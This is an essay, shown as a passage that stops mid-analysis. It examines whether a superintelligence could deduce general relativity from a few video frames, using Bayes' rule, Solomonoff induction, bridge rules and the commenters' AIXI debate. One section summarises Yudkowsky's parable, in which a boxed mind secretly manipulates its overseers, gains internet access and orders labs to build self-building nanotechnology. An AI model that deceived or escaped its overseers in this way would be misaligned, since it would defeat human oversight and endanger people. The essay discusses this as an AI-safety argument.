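# Whether a superintelligence could deduce physics from a few frames of video

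## The claim and the story it comes from

In *That Alien Message* (May 2008), a short story with a moral, Eliezer Yudkowsky asserted that a superintelligence (a mind far beyond any human one) watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, among its hypotheses by the third frame. Yudkowsky is an American writer on AI and a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Physicists took centuries to work out the laws that govern falling bodies, with the help of astronomical tables, purpose-built instruments and a great deal of argument. A more capable mind might have needed less, and Yudkowsky's passage started a small but persistent controversy among people who write about AI over how much less.

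In April 2023 titotal, a pseudonymous blogger with a doctorate in physics, argued in a long reply, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, that the passage was wrong, or at least misleading. The passage can be read in several ways, so the two writers are partly arguing about different claims. Distinguishing these readings requires the story itself, a little physics and one rule of probability.

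### The story

The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on our scale and potential Einsteins are one in a thousand instead of one in a million. One night, stars all over the galaxy begin to change brightness, one about every second, each by a factor of exactly 256. The changes are timed to reach Earth at regular intervals. Read as bright or dim, they form a string of binary digits, and most of the planet's brainpower is devoted to reading it.

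The digits fall into groups of 32, each made of four groups of eight. After about five hours, at the 16,385th digit, the sequence begins roughly to repeat. Since 16,384 is 512 times 32, people lay the groups out in rows of 512 cells. Neighbouring cells are more alike along a row than down a column. This counts against the obvious guess, a flat picture with four colour channels, because an ordinary picture on a symmetrical grid would not show that difference. The stars stop after 256 rows. The whole message takes a month and a half and contains 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits.

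After years of work on this First Grid, researchers are left with two theories. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, where three of the dimensions differ in some way from the other two. In the other, it encodes a cellular automaton, a lattice of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. To guard against fooling themselves, the researchers occasionally show gifted students only the first 32 rows and test how well the students' models predict the remaining 224. The students keep arriving at the same two theories and find nothing better. There are also elaborate models fitted to the entire grid, but everyone considers them worthless.

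The Second Grid comes ten years later. Its first 128 bits make it clear that the grid fits small movements of the objects in the five-dimensional space and looks nothing like the next state of any leading automaton. This settles the geometry, so the physicists turn to dynamics, the laws by which the objects move. One group, having looked only at the first 32 rows, writes down equations that seem elegant and predict the rest of the grid well. These become the dominant guess, but Yudkowsky calls them "underspecified" because they are not enough to make a universe run. Many people then start trying to guess the missing laws.

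After another ten years, the Third Grid arrives and provides second derivatives. Detecting acceleration takes three snapshots, because two show only a change in position. With this new information, people have to make a major change to their theory. The Fourth Grid adds little, and the Fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

Even in the story, the characters learn to predict the next frame well long before they know the laws of physics behind it. After one grid, they have two incompatible theories of what the grid is. After two, they have equations that predict well but are incomplete. Millennia of frames later, when the aliens are trying to teach them a word for "rock", Yudkowsky notes that they still do not fully know the physics of the other universe.

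The characters also start with telescopes, computers and a mature physics, which matters because a machine switched on in front of a webcam might have none of these. Yudkowsky anticipates part of this worry. He argues that minds that had never seen a three-dimensional scene projected onto a flat surface would still have invented vector spaces and projections, and that minds that had never seen a billiard ball accelerate would still have invented calculus, if only to solve optimisation problems. That is plausible for mathematics, but it is a weaker answer to the advantage the characters get from experience of an actual universe and the kinds of laws that tend to hold there. The Fifth Grid also matches the prediction only because Yudkowsky wrote it that way. The story can vividly illustrate how a few images might determine a great deal, but whether three images of an apple do so depends on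 the physical facts about apples and cameras.

### The apple sentence

Yudkowsky concludes from the story, in his own voice, that Einstein came nowhere near making efficient use of sensory data. He argues that Riemann devised his geometries before Einstein had a use for them, and that the physics of our universe is not very complicated in absolute terms. He claims that a Bayesian superintelligence connected to a webcam "would invent General Relativity" by the third frame of a falling apple. The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newtonian mechanics, but it would be "under direct consideration". He adds that the superintelligence might guess the theory from the first frame if that frame included a bent blade of grass.

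Yudkowsky's claim is bold, but he hedges it. He allows that Newtonian mechanics may remain favoured over general relativity, and he says only that a blade of grass "might" be enough to suggest general relativity. He does not hedge his next remark, that our own civilisation would also think of general relativity if it had ten years to study each frame.

Newton's mechanics combines laws of motion, which apply to any force, with a law of gravitation, which describes one particular force. Under the laws of motion, a body with no net force on it keeps a constant velocity. A force F gives a body of mass m an acceleration a such that F = ma. When one body pushes or pulls another, the second pushes or pulls back equally hard. The law of gravitation says that any two bodies attract each other with a force F = GMm/r², where M and m are their masses, r is the distance between their centres and G is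 a constant of nature. If M is the Earth's mass and m is an apple's, combining this law with F = ma cancels the apple's mass and gives a = GM/r², about 9.8 metres per second per second near the ground. During a short fall r hardly changes, so the acceleration is nearly constant and the distance fallen grows as the square of the time. A film of a falling apple can show that last pattern, but it doesn't directly show the Earth's huge mass or the inverse-square law.

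General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, describes gravity as the curvature of spacetime (space and time taken together as four dimensions) rather than as a force. Mass and energy cause the curvature, and a body with no forces acting on it follows the straightest path the curvature allows. In *Einstein's Speed* (2008), the post that came just before the story, Yudkowsky gives the standard illustration that the Earth goes round the Sun along the equivalent of a straight line. Heavy and light things fall alike because the mass that resists a push always equals the mass on which gravity pulls. Newton's theory leaves this equality as a coincidence, but if gravity is a form of inertia, the two could hardly differ. Einstein's equations use Riemann's geometry and set a measure of curvature equal to a measure of the matter and energy present. Where gravity is weak and speeds are far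 below that of light, their predictions nearly match Newton's. Astronomers can tell the two theories apart by the slow turning of Mercury's orbit or the bending of starlight near the Sun, but webcam footage of an apple's fall is not enough to distinguish them.

### Bayes' rule and bits of evidence

The word "Bayesian" in the apple sentence refers to a rule for revising beliefs. Take two rival hypotheses, A and B. Each has a prior, the probability the reasoner gives it before seeing the images. Dividing A's prior by B's gives the prior odds. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the images are if A is true than if B is true. Bayes' rule in odds form is then a single multiplication:

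odds after the images = odds before the images × likelihood ratio

Suppose A is the hypothesis that falling things speed up and B is the hypothesis that they fall at a steady speed. After two frames, a reasoner thinks B is eight times as probable as A. The third frame shows the apple lower than a steady speed would put it, and suppose this is 32 times as probable under A as under B. The frame doesn't rule out B, because a blurred image or a gust of wind could also produce it. The odds for A rise from 1/8 to 1/8 × 32 = 4. If A and B are the only options, A's probability rises from 11 per cent to 80 per cent.

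Evidence is convenient to measure in bits, where each bit doubles the odds of one hypothesis relative to another. A likelihood ratio of 32 is therefore five bits. In the example, three of those bits cancel the prior odds against A, and the other two leave A favored by 4 to 1. Twenty bits are enough to bring a hypothesis from million-to-one odds against it to about even odds, which is why a message of four million digits can seem to hold unlimited evidence.

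But a frame may contain millions of bits of image data and no bits of evidence on a given question, because both hypotheses predict the same pixels. For example, Newton's and Einstein's theories predict practically the same fall for an apple, so the likelihood ratio between them is practically 1 and the video leaves their prior odds unchanged. This is a good reason for Yudkowsky's hedge about the dominant hypothesis.

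Yudkowsky also writes that one further bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. This is easiest to check when each hypothesis predicts the next digit with certainty. Let p be the share of the probability on hypotheses that predict a 1. A 1 arrives with probability p and eliminates 1 − p, while a 0 arrives with probability 1 − p and eliminates p. The expected loss is 2p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half, where it equals one half. He adds that a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit provides no information about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated across the worlds the reasoner thinks possible. Both provisos matter a good deal for the apple, because successive frames of video are highly repetitive and much of physics leaves no obvious trace in them.

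### Three readings

On the weak reading of the apple sentence, the reasoner invents the equations of general relativity as a piece of mathematics. On the middle reading, after seeing three frames, it also considers general relativity likely enough to be worth tracking as a description of the world it sees. On the strong reading, the images are enough to identify general relativity as the correct theory.

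Some of Yudkowsky's language suits the weak reading. He talks about inventing, about Riemann's geometry being available in advance, and about "crazy math" that people devised without any prompting from nature. Yet on this reading the video of the apple adds nothing, because an ideal reasoner (an imagined mind that considers every computable hypothesis and updates without error or limits on computing) would have general relativity among its hypotheses before the camera came on. titotal rejects the weak reading for a related reason, arguing that talk of a dominant hypothesis and of a theory under "direct" consideration (titotal has "active") implies that the superintelligence has deduced something. A monkey at a typewriter could produce Newton's equation without deducing it, so for titotal what matters is whether the knowledge gained from the frames could be *used*. That seems right, since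 there would be little reason to mention the third frame if the frames made no difference.

Nor do the words fit the strong reading. A theory that may trail behind Newton's is not one that the images have singled out.

That leaves the middle reading, which an earlier version of the claim supports. In *Changing the Definition of Science* (2008), from the same month, Yudkowsky describes the steps he has in mind. The superintelligence sees an apple fall for the first time, notices that its position varies with the square of the time, invents calculus and generalises Newton's laws. It then notices that those laws involve action at a distance, since the Earth pulls on the apple with nothing in between to carry the pull. It looks for alternatives in which influences travel from place to place, works out a relativistic physics around a hypothetical speed limit, and concludes that general relativity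 "might be worth testing". Almost all the work after the first step is reasoning about what a satisfactory law would look like. Yudkowsky does introduce the sequence as a case of reaching "correct conclusions" from very little sensory information, which suggests a stronger reading, but the sequence ends with a theory that still needs to be tested.

The middle reading is vague because Yudkowsky does not say how probable a hypothesis must be to count as "under direct consideration". The threshold could be one chance in a hundred or one in a billion. A person can consider only a few theories at once, so for a person the phrase implies a fairly high probability. But a mind that tracks a trillion theories could be considering one at odds that no physicist would take seriously.

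In *Einstein's Speed*, he argues that to suggest general relativity at all, Einstein must already have had enough evidence to pick it out from the mass of possible theories, and that only a little more would have justified near-certainty. In an invented example, a theory that starts at one chance in a hundred million needs about 20 bits of evidence to reach one in a hundred. Seven more bits make it roughly an even bet, and another ten bring the odds to about a thousand to one in its favor. Most of the evidence is needed before anyone would call the theory a serious candidate. If the images have to supply that evidence for general relativity, the middle reading requires them to provide most of what the strong reading requires.

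The claim does not require the frames to single out general relativity, because the evidence may make several theories more probable at once. Frames that show steady acceleration could favor both Newton's and Einstein's theories over many worse ones without distinguishing between the two. General relativity would then be a hypothesis worth considering, though the apple could never confirm it. Whether the superintelligence would actually come up with Newton's theory, or would rank hundreds of simpler laws above both, depends on its priors.

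titotal's target lies somewhere above the middle reading, and has two parts. From three frames of an apple and nothing else, the superintelligence would give a high probability to Newtonian mechanics, including the law of gravitation, which would stand near the top of its ranking. From a single frame of an apple and a single frame of grass, it would give general relativity "a decently high likelihood". Both parts go further than the text they interpret. Yudkowsky's sentence names Newtonian mechanics, which could mean the laws of motion without universal gravitation, and his "might guess" about the grass has become a firm expectation. titotal is open about this, disclaims any attempt at mind-reading, and says that the interpretation matches what commenters took the passage to mean. Still, a refutation of these two propositions would leave it possible that general relativity deserves some modest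 probability. The physical arguments that titotal brings bear on the middle reading as well, since a theory to which the images lend no support has only its prior to live on.

### An ideal reasoner and a machine

*That Alien Message* describes two kinds of mind. The first is a theoretical limit that nobody could build. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Solomonoff induction, a formal scheme that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity, and asks the reader to imagine infinite computing power simulating every universe with simple physics. The second, the "Bayesian superintelligence" at the webcam, seems to be less powerful. Yudkowsky writes that he would like to say that no one, including such a superintelligence, will ever come remotely close to using sensory information efficiently. He doesn't assert this because he doesn't trust himself to set limits for minds of that kind, but he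 would bet on it, "Just not at very extreme odds."

If an ideal reasoner could not use a set of images to tell two physical laws apart, no machine could either. But a machine may still fail where an ideal reasoner would succeed, because it has finite time and has to find the right hypothesis before it can weigh it.

Yudkowsky seems to regard finding the right hypothesis as part of the feat. In 2009 a LessWrong post, *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, cited a program that recovers equations from measurements as support for his claim. A comment, evidently his, rejected that support and called the program "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo". Another commenter had pointed out that its makers told it to look for conserved quantities, in a situation they chose because that advice works there.

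### What the claim was for

The story is a parable about AI in which the humans, who are quick, clever and shut inside a simulation, stand for an artificial mind, and the slow aliens who send the grids stand for us. The humans work out the aliens' psychology, persuade them to grant access to their internet, read their physics papers and send orders to their laboratories, which unwittingly make the first parts of a self-building nanotechnology. This takes the humans half a billion years, but only three days pass for the aliens, who never suspect anything.

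Yudkowsky was answering people who take comfort in the fact that a finite amount of data supports only a finite amount of deduction. He agrees that there is a bound, but objects to their assumption that it must lie close to what a clever human could do. He compares them to someone who hears that a supernova's output is bounded and puts on a flame-retardant jumpsuit. The next day's post, *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), makes the same point with a diagram. A line runs from mouse to chimpanzee to village idiot to Einstein, all bunched near the left-hand end, and then continues a long way to the right. This implies that anyone hoping to keep a powerful AI safe by restricting what it can see may underestimate how much it can deduce from the little it does see.

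That argument does not depend on the apple example. The humans in the story win because they are enormously faster than the aliens and because of what they read on the aliens' network, and by then they have been receiving frames for millennia. Even if three frames supported nothing beyond "red things accelerate downwards", a fast and capable machine with an internet connection would be just as worrying. The apple sentence illustrates how far the limit might be above human ability, and it could be exaggerated without making the general point wrong.

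titotal concedes much of this. No real system of human-level intelligence or above would be anywhere near as starved of data as the one in the thought experiment, the post ends by saying, and titotal doubts that hearing about the limits of an AI with two frames will reassure anybody. What titotal holds on to is a principle: some deductions are beyond even the greatest intelligence unless it has the right observations, and the right observations often require equipment that someone has built for the purpose.

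Yudkowsky's more recent position allows for that. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page in the online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that even a civilisation of extremely intelligent reasoners must sometimes wait for results. Its example is a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast. But the page also argues that thought can often replace experiment, because existing data already contain the answer for someone able to see it.

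The page's main example is general relativity. The theory wasn't tested on new observations until the eclipse of 1919, but according to the page, the wait held up no real progress because the theory already explained the motion of Mercury, which Newton's did not. titotal also mentions Mercury but draws the opposite lesson, that Einstein knew of the discrepancy in its orbit because astronomers had spent centuries measuring that orbit through telescopes.

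## How an ideal reasoner would weigh possible laws

Whether a reasoner could learn from three frames what took astronomers centuries depends partly on what it believes before seeing the first. Bayes' rule revises a prior probability in light of evidence, but it doesn't determine the prior. People in this debate usually choose the prior using Solomonoff induction, which the American researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. *That Alien Message* uses it as the theoretical limit, and one of titotal's critics built a whole reply around it.

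### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff treated every computer program as a hypothesis about the data. If the webcam's frames are written as one long string of bits, every program whose output begins with that string is a candidate explanation. A program is itself a string of bits, and Solomonoff gives a program of L bits a prior weight of 2^(−L).

The weight has a simple origin. Suppose someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each digit. The chance of hitting on one particular five-digit program is 1/32, and every further digit halves the chance. (The language must be one in which no complete program is the beginning of another. Otherwise the weights could add up to more than one.)

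The reasoner then runs every program, deletes those whose output doesn't match the frames, and predicts what comes next by combining the remaining programs' predictions according to their weights. Here is a toy case with only three programs, where the data arrive one digit at a time.

| Program | Output | Length | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-zeros | 000000… | 3 bits | 64/512 |
| Alternator | 010101… | 5 bits | 16/512 |
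| Switcher | 0101, then 1 for ever | 9 bits | 1/512 |

The weights add up to 81/512, so all-zeros starts with 79 per cent of the probability and the alternator with 20 per cent. All three programs predict the first digit, 0, so the probabilities stay the same. The reasoner gives a 21 per cent chance that the second digit will be 1. It is 1, so the reasoner rules out all-zeros, and the alternator's share rises to 16/17, or 94 per cent. The next two digits, 0 and 1, fit both remaining programs. For the fifth digit, the alternator predicts 0 and the switcher predicts 1, so the reasoner expects a 0 with 94 per cent confidence. If the digit were 1 instead, the reasoner would rule out the alternator and give the switcher all the probability, despite its length.

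Data can raise a program's probability only by eliminating its rivals, so two programs that both reproduce the frames keep the odds set by their lengths. The odds between the alternator and the switcher start at 16 to 1 and stay there until one of them fails to match the data.

Real frames also contain noise, a random speckle that no short program would print. A program can still reproduce them if it includes a list of corrections, but each bit of that list halves the program's weight. Alternatively, the reasoner can use hypotheses that assign probabilities to the pixels, and multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the pixels that appeared. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2016), builds on a theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter that the two methods yield exactly the same set of predictors. Noise reduces the weight by about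 the same factor either way. If a hypothesis gave the actual speckle one chance in 2^1,000,000, its weight falls by that factor, much as a program's weight does when it includes a million-bit list.

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) sets out a strong guarantee for this scheme. A predictor's penalty on each digit is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the digit that appeared, so a confident mistake adds a large penalty. Over a string of any length, the total penalty for the mixture of all hypotheses exceeds that of any single hypothesis in it by at most −log₂ of that hypothesis's prior weight. The alternator began with 16/81 of the probability, so a reasoner using the toy mixture can never incur more than about 2.3 bits of extra penalty in total compared with someone who knew from the start that the alternator was right.

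This is probably the best formal support for the apple claim. If a program containing the true laws is short, an ideal reasoner will soon predict almost as well as if it had known them all along. But the guarantee limits only the total loss, not when the losses occur. If the right program is millions of bits long, the reasoner may still be predicting worse at the third frame than it would if it had known the laws. The guarantee also covers only prediction, and a reasoner can predict the next frame well while dividing its probability among many programs with different laws.

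### The choice of language

The lengths in the table depend on the programming language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates this with a string of ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes two short lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then ones needs a counter and a second loop, so a reasoner who measures length in Python expects another zero. But someone could design a language, which Neth calls "gruesome", in which zeros-then-ones is a basic command and plain zeros take the extra code, and a reasoner who measures length in that language expects a one.

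The same thing can happen in the toy case. Suppose that in another language the switcher takes 4 bits and the alternator 9. After 0101 the odds are 32 to 1 for the switcher, so the reasoner expects a 1 next with 97 per cent probability, the opposite of its earlier forecast from the same data and rule.

The standard reply is a theorem that Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each discovered in the 1960s. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, someone can write an interpreter in A that runs programs written in B. Adding that interpreter to the front of the shortest B program for a string gives an A program for the same string, so the description length in A is at most the description length in B plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, so the two description lengths differ by at most a constant that depends on the languages but not on the string.

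With enough data, a constant hardly matters. If the interpreter takes 5,000 bits and the data run to billions, the disagreement per digit is negligible. Neth explains that reasoners who use different languages will, with probability one, converge in their forecasts in the long run. But three frames of an apple are very far from the long run. Sterkenburg points out that the constant can be arbitrarily large, and that a suitable choice of language can make any finite string as simple as one likes.

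Three frames contain far more than 5,000 digits, but most of those digits have no bearing on the laws. If the frames carry 100 bits of evidence for one law over another, a change of language that shifts the comparison by 5,000 bits would outweigh that evidence.

Sterkenburg argues that making a case for one language as the natural one amounts to arguing for a particular set of assumptions about the world, which Solomonoff's theory does not supply. It seems fair to reply that nobody would seriously propose a language with a built-in command for apples that fall for three frames and then rise, and the differences among the languages people actually use are presumably modest. Solomonoff long regarded the dependence on a language as a serious flaw and looked for an objective choice, but later in life he came to accept it as the place where prior information enters.

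In the apple example, the language used to describe the laws may already contain some of the physics. General relativity has a short description in a language with built-in commands for curved spaces. A physicist would have good reasons to choose such a language, but those reasons come from centuries of observations that a newly switched-on mind would not have made.

The preference for short programs raises a similar worry. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter writes that Solomonoff's prior solves the old problem of choosing initial probabilities, since the resulting forecasts converge on the true ones. Sterkenburg accepts that they converge but denies that this justifies a preference for simplicity. The proof assumes that a computable process generates the data, and Solomonoff's mixture already gives some weight to every computable process. Any mixture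 over a countable list of hypotheses will converge on the truth if the truth is on the list, whether or not the mixture favors short hypotheses. So the theorem gives no independent reason to think that a short law is likely to be true. The reasoner has to assume this from the start, though the assumption may well be reasonable.

### Laws, starting conditions and bridge rules

A program that prints webcam frames needs more than physical laws. In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009), where the observer is a video camera, Hutter lists what else it needs: the starting conditions, the random noise, the observer's location in the world, and what the observer can perceive. The last two make up the bridge rules, the part of a hypothesis that connects a world with given laws to these particular pixels. Hutter would pick the theory that minimizes the combined length of two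 programs, one that generates the world and one that extracts the camera's record from it.

His most extreme example shows why the digits needed for extraction have to be counted. A tiny program can print the whole numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on), forming an endless string that contains every possible film, coded as digits. The program is in a sense a perfect theory of the webcam, but using it requires specifying where in the string the film begins, and for a typical film that takes about as many digits as the film itself.

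For a less exotic example, suppose the data are all the astronomical tables available in 1600. A model with the Earth at the centre describes more or less directly what observers saw. A model with the Sun at the centre has simpler laws, but it needs extra code to convert its orbits into positions as seen from a moving Earth. If both models were perfectly accurate, Hutter says, the Sun-centred one should be preferred only if its laws save more bits than the conversion adds. In fact, the Sun-centred model was also more accurate, so the Earth-centred one needs additional bits to correct its errors.

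Hutter guesses that a program for the Standard Model (the theory of all known particles and every force except gravity) together with gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes. He conjectures that the shortest version might be a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits. Locating an observer would take far fewer bits. If all the stars that have ever existed, perhaps 3 × 10²², are numbered by date of birth, it takes about 75 bits to pick out the Sun. It takes three more to pick out the Earth from eight planets, and another 33 to pick out one person from seven billion.

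These 111 bits are only part of the information needed to specify a view of an apple, because they assume that the program has already produced a universe with this Sun and this Earth in it. Hutter sets random noise aside when he makes the estimate. But if chance plays a part in physics, then laws and a simple beginning don't determine which stars form or which apple drops in front of which camera. The program must either list how the chance events turned out or generate every outcome and specify which one to look at, and Hutter's number string suggests that either option adds to the program's length. The total number of bits then depends on how rare a camera that records exactly these frames is among all the places and histories that the laws allow.

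### The exchange under titotal's post

Commenters on titotal's post argued over these same quantities in round numbers. One complained that titotal had imagined a clever human doing a modelling exercise, and suggested using AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, to estimate what a superintelligence could do. AIXI combines Solomonoff induction with a rule for choosing the actions with the highest expected reward. Watching an apple through a webcam requires no actions, so in this case AIXI amounts to Solomonoff induction.

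The commenter guessed that general relativity or quantum field theory (the framework behind the Standard Model) would take less than a kilobyte to write in something like Python. The images provide a couple of megabytes, which would be "overkill". Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, which suggests a space with objects in it. Successive frames suggest time, and shadows suggest a source of light. An ideal reasoner would combine such clues into a decent model of the reality it was in.

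A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, half of Hutter's conjectured minimum and a twentieth of his ten-page program, though his figures cover both theories. The guess is optimistic but not absurd. Solomonoff induction gives shorter programs more weight, regardless of how long they take to run, so the code can be as slow and crude as one likes.

Another commenter accepted the kilobyte figure but denied that it mattered, because to arrive at Newtonian gravity the reasoner must also infer that there is a camera, that it is taking a picture, that this is happening on a planet the size of the Earth, and that the planet has apples. Specifying all of that takes many more bits than specifying the laws. The scheme penalizes every bit equally, whether it belongs to a law or to a bridge rule, so this commenter expected AIXI to put most of its probability on hypotheses with more complicated laws than Newton's and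 simpler bridge rules.

The first commenter agreed that this was a good point but doubted that bridge rules were so complex. A hundred or even a thousand items, each about as complex as Newtonian physics, might fit into a few megabytes. That could be enough for general relativity, quantum field theory and "a megabyte of bridging laws", with some data on local conditions. For a film of an apple falling in a forest, with sky and ground in view, the commenter thought a gigabyte of video might be enough, and would have been confused if a terabyte were needed.

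This reply is flawed because a hypothesis can fit into the available space and still lose to a shorter one. In the commenter's own figures, the laws take 8,000 bits and the bridge rules take 8 million. A rival whose laws are ten times as long needs 72,000 more bits for them. If its bridge rules are just one per cent shorter, they take 80,000 fewer bits, and the rival is 8,000 bits shorter overall. The odds in its favor are then 2^8000 to 1, a number with more than 2,400 digits. When the bridge rules are a thousand times as long as the laws, small differences in the length of the bridge rules decide which laws are favored.

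Still, the many bits needed to describe the apple and the planet do not by themselves count against the true laws. Bits that every hypothesis needs cancel out of the odds. For example, a hypothesis with real physics and one with fake physics both have to specify the pattern of spots on the apple's skin, so those bits favor neither. The objection works only for bits that a rival hypothesis can do without.

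Real physics does seem to need extra description, such as a planet and a lens, to get from its laws to the pixels of a video. A simpler alternative is a world that is just a flat grid of colored cells, in which a red patch slides downwards a little faster at each step. It has no planet, lens or third dimension. Its laws are odd and specific, but they give the pixels almost directly because the world is already a picture. With three frames of a plain apple against a plain wall, it is hard to see what real physics could explain that would justify the extra description of an Earth. A richer scene changes the comparison. If the apple turns as it falls, and its highlight, shadow and blur all change together, a solid object under a lamp accounts for all of these changes, while the flat world needs a separate rule for each. This favors solid objects and light long before it favors any theory of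 gravitation.

titotal's own pictures provide a neat illustration. The apple came from a computer-generated video and the grass from a project in Blender, a program for three-dimensional graphics, and titotal reports that neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's appears in the code. So programs that produce convincing apples without a law of gravitation do exist.

An ideal reasoner need not penalize complexity equally in laws and bridge rules. In an online discussion, one participant sketched a prior that selects the physics mainly for its short description and the translation into observations mainly for being easy to compute. This would reduce the penalty on bridge rules and make the true laws more probable. It would also assume that the world has simple laws and complicated viewpoints. We have good evidence for that assumption from sources other than the three pictures of an apple.

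### The program that stores the pictures

The crudest rival explanation is a program that contains no laws and just stores the three frames as data and prints them. Such a program exists for any finite string, so at least one explanation always fits the data. A commenter under titotal's post correctly cited it to show that the frames do not uniquely determine the laws, but it is a weaker rival than it looks.

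Its first weakness is its length, which is roughly that of the frames after compression. A program with laws has a fixed cost, for the laws and the bridge rules, plus a cost per frame for whatever they leave unexplained. Let F be the fixed cost, C the cost of storing a frame and R the cost of the leftovers in a frame. After n frames the stored pictures cost nC and the theory costs F + nR. The stored pictures lose once

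n × (C − R) > F

Suppose, for illustration, that a stored frame takes 4 million bits and that the theory leaves 3 million bits of noise per frame. The theory then saves a million bits per frame, so it makes up for the fixed 8,008,000 bits from the exchange at the ninth frame. At the third frame, its description is still about 5 million bits longer than the stored pictures. If the bridge rules took a tenth of a megabyte, the theory would give the shorter description from the first frame. Whether three frames are enough therefore depends on how long the bridge rules are and how much of each frame the theory explains, and the commenters had only guesses for both.

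The other weakness appears when a fourth frame arrives. A program that stores three pictures must still output something for the fourth, perhaps a black screen, and the reasoner discards the program when the real frame differs. A program that also stores the fourth picture still fits the data, but it was longer from the beginning by the full size of that picture. Storing pictures never helps predict the next one, whereas a program that contains a theory needs extra length only for the noise in each frame.

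However, a program may not need a law of gravitation to beat the stored pictures. It can store the first frame, then shift the red patch downwards and correct the pixels that come out wrong, much as ordinary video compression does. This takes little fixed code and exploits most of the resemblance between frames, so after three frames it may well beat both the stored pictures and the full theory.

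Other rivals agree with a good theory about everything so far and depart from it later, for example by having apples fall normally for three frames and then rise. Frames from before the departure can't count against such a program, so only the prior can favor the good theory. If the exception takes 20 extra bits to write, the prior favors the plain law by about a million to one. This is sensible, but it depends on using a language in which a law with an exception takes more bits to write than the law alone.

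### An ideal that nobody can run

Even a faster computer could not carry out Solomonoff induction, because the reasoner has to know what each program prints to delete the ones that fail. Some programs run for a long time without printing anything, and no general method can determine whether they will ever print another digit.

Solomonoff's ideal would eventually learn every computable pattern, but no program can, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963. In Sterkenburg's short version of the argument, a second program runs any given computable predictor and builds an endless string by always writing down the digit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. Because a program generates the string, it has a computable pattern. Yet the predictor never gives the correct digit more than a 50 per cent chance, so it never learns that pattern.

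People who use the ideal as a guide to real machines reply that a machine could approximate it, for instance by running each program for a limited number of steps. The approximation improves with more steps and matches the ideal when the steps are unlimited. But Sterkenburg argues that this means very little at any finite stage, because any method a computer can run counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction under some choice of language and step limit. So even if a superintelligence would approximate the ideal, it could do well or badly on three frames of an apple.

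Neth shows that two defenses of the ideal conflict. Defenders answer the objection that its forecasts depend on the choice of language by saying that different versions of the ideal converge, and they answer the objection that no one can run it by saying that approximations exist. But two runnable approximations may fail to converge. Each may rule out some pattern that the other allows, and shared evidence can then move their forecasts further apart.

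The two kinds of reasoner would also differ in what they count as noise. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of how much an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, because the usual measures assume unlimited computing power. One of its examples is a pseudorandom number generator, a short program whose output looks like coin tosses. If the grain in a computer-made film came from such a generator, an ideal reasoner could find the program and predict every speck, while a limited observer would see only randomness.

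Commenters under titotal's post disagreed about how much this matters. One asked whether titotal meant to refute the claim that AIXI could infer the laws from a video or the claim that a physically possible superintelligence could. Those who favored the AIXI comparison asked readers to assume enormous computing power. A sceptic replied that this was the same as assuming the machine could solve any search problem as fast as the scenario required. The size of the search supports the sceptic, at least if the machine uses brute force. There are about 10^2408 possible one-kilobyte strings, but only something like 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

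The sceptic also argued that an ordinary computer can faithfully simulate only the simplest quantum systems in a reasonable time, so a limited version of AIXI would settle on an approximation of quantum theory that needed less computation. Without experiments, it would have no simpler systems on which to test anything better. The reply was that a superintelligence need not simulate its hypotheses. It could build rough models of what it saw, notice symmetries in them, and ask which simple theories have those symmetries. This is closer to how physicists work, and they found general relativity without trying 10^2408 programs. But this kind of search depends on good hunches about where to look, and Solomonoff's theorems don't show how good a machine's hunches would be, or whether it could have them before it had seen much of the world.

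By the end, the commenter who had introduced AIXI was unsure it was the right thing to approximate, and defended it mainly as a way to estimate what a superintelligence could not do. The commenter thought the proper method would be to estimate the description lengths of the major physical theories, work out how much incompressible data a video of a falling apple contains, and check whether that data bears on the bridge rules. The commenter had not tried this because it would take more effort than it was worth.

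## What three frames of a falling apple measure

The commenters under titotal's post could only guess how much useful data a film of an apple contains, but the amount about the apple's motion is easy to calculate. Suppose a webcam takes 30 frames a second, and somebody lets go of an apple at the moment of the first frame. The picture is 1,080 pixels high and covers 2 metres vertically, so each pixel covers a little under 2 millimetres. The camera is still and level, the apple stays at the same distance from it, and air resistance is negligible at such low speeds.

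### Three positions and one acceleration

A body that starts from rest with constant acceleration a falls a distance ½at² in time t. If a is 9.8 metres per second per second, the film shows the apple at the following positions.

| Frame | Time | Distance fallen | Distance in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/30 s | 5.4 mm | 2.9 pixels |
| 3 | 2/30 s | 21.8 mm | 11.8 pixels |

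The apple falls 5.4 mm between the first two frames and 16.3 mm between the next two. The increase, 10.9 mm, is the second difference, which is the third position minus twice the second plus the first. It equals the acceleration multiplied by the square of the time between frames, here 9.8 × (1/30)² metres. In the picture it is about 5.9 pixels.

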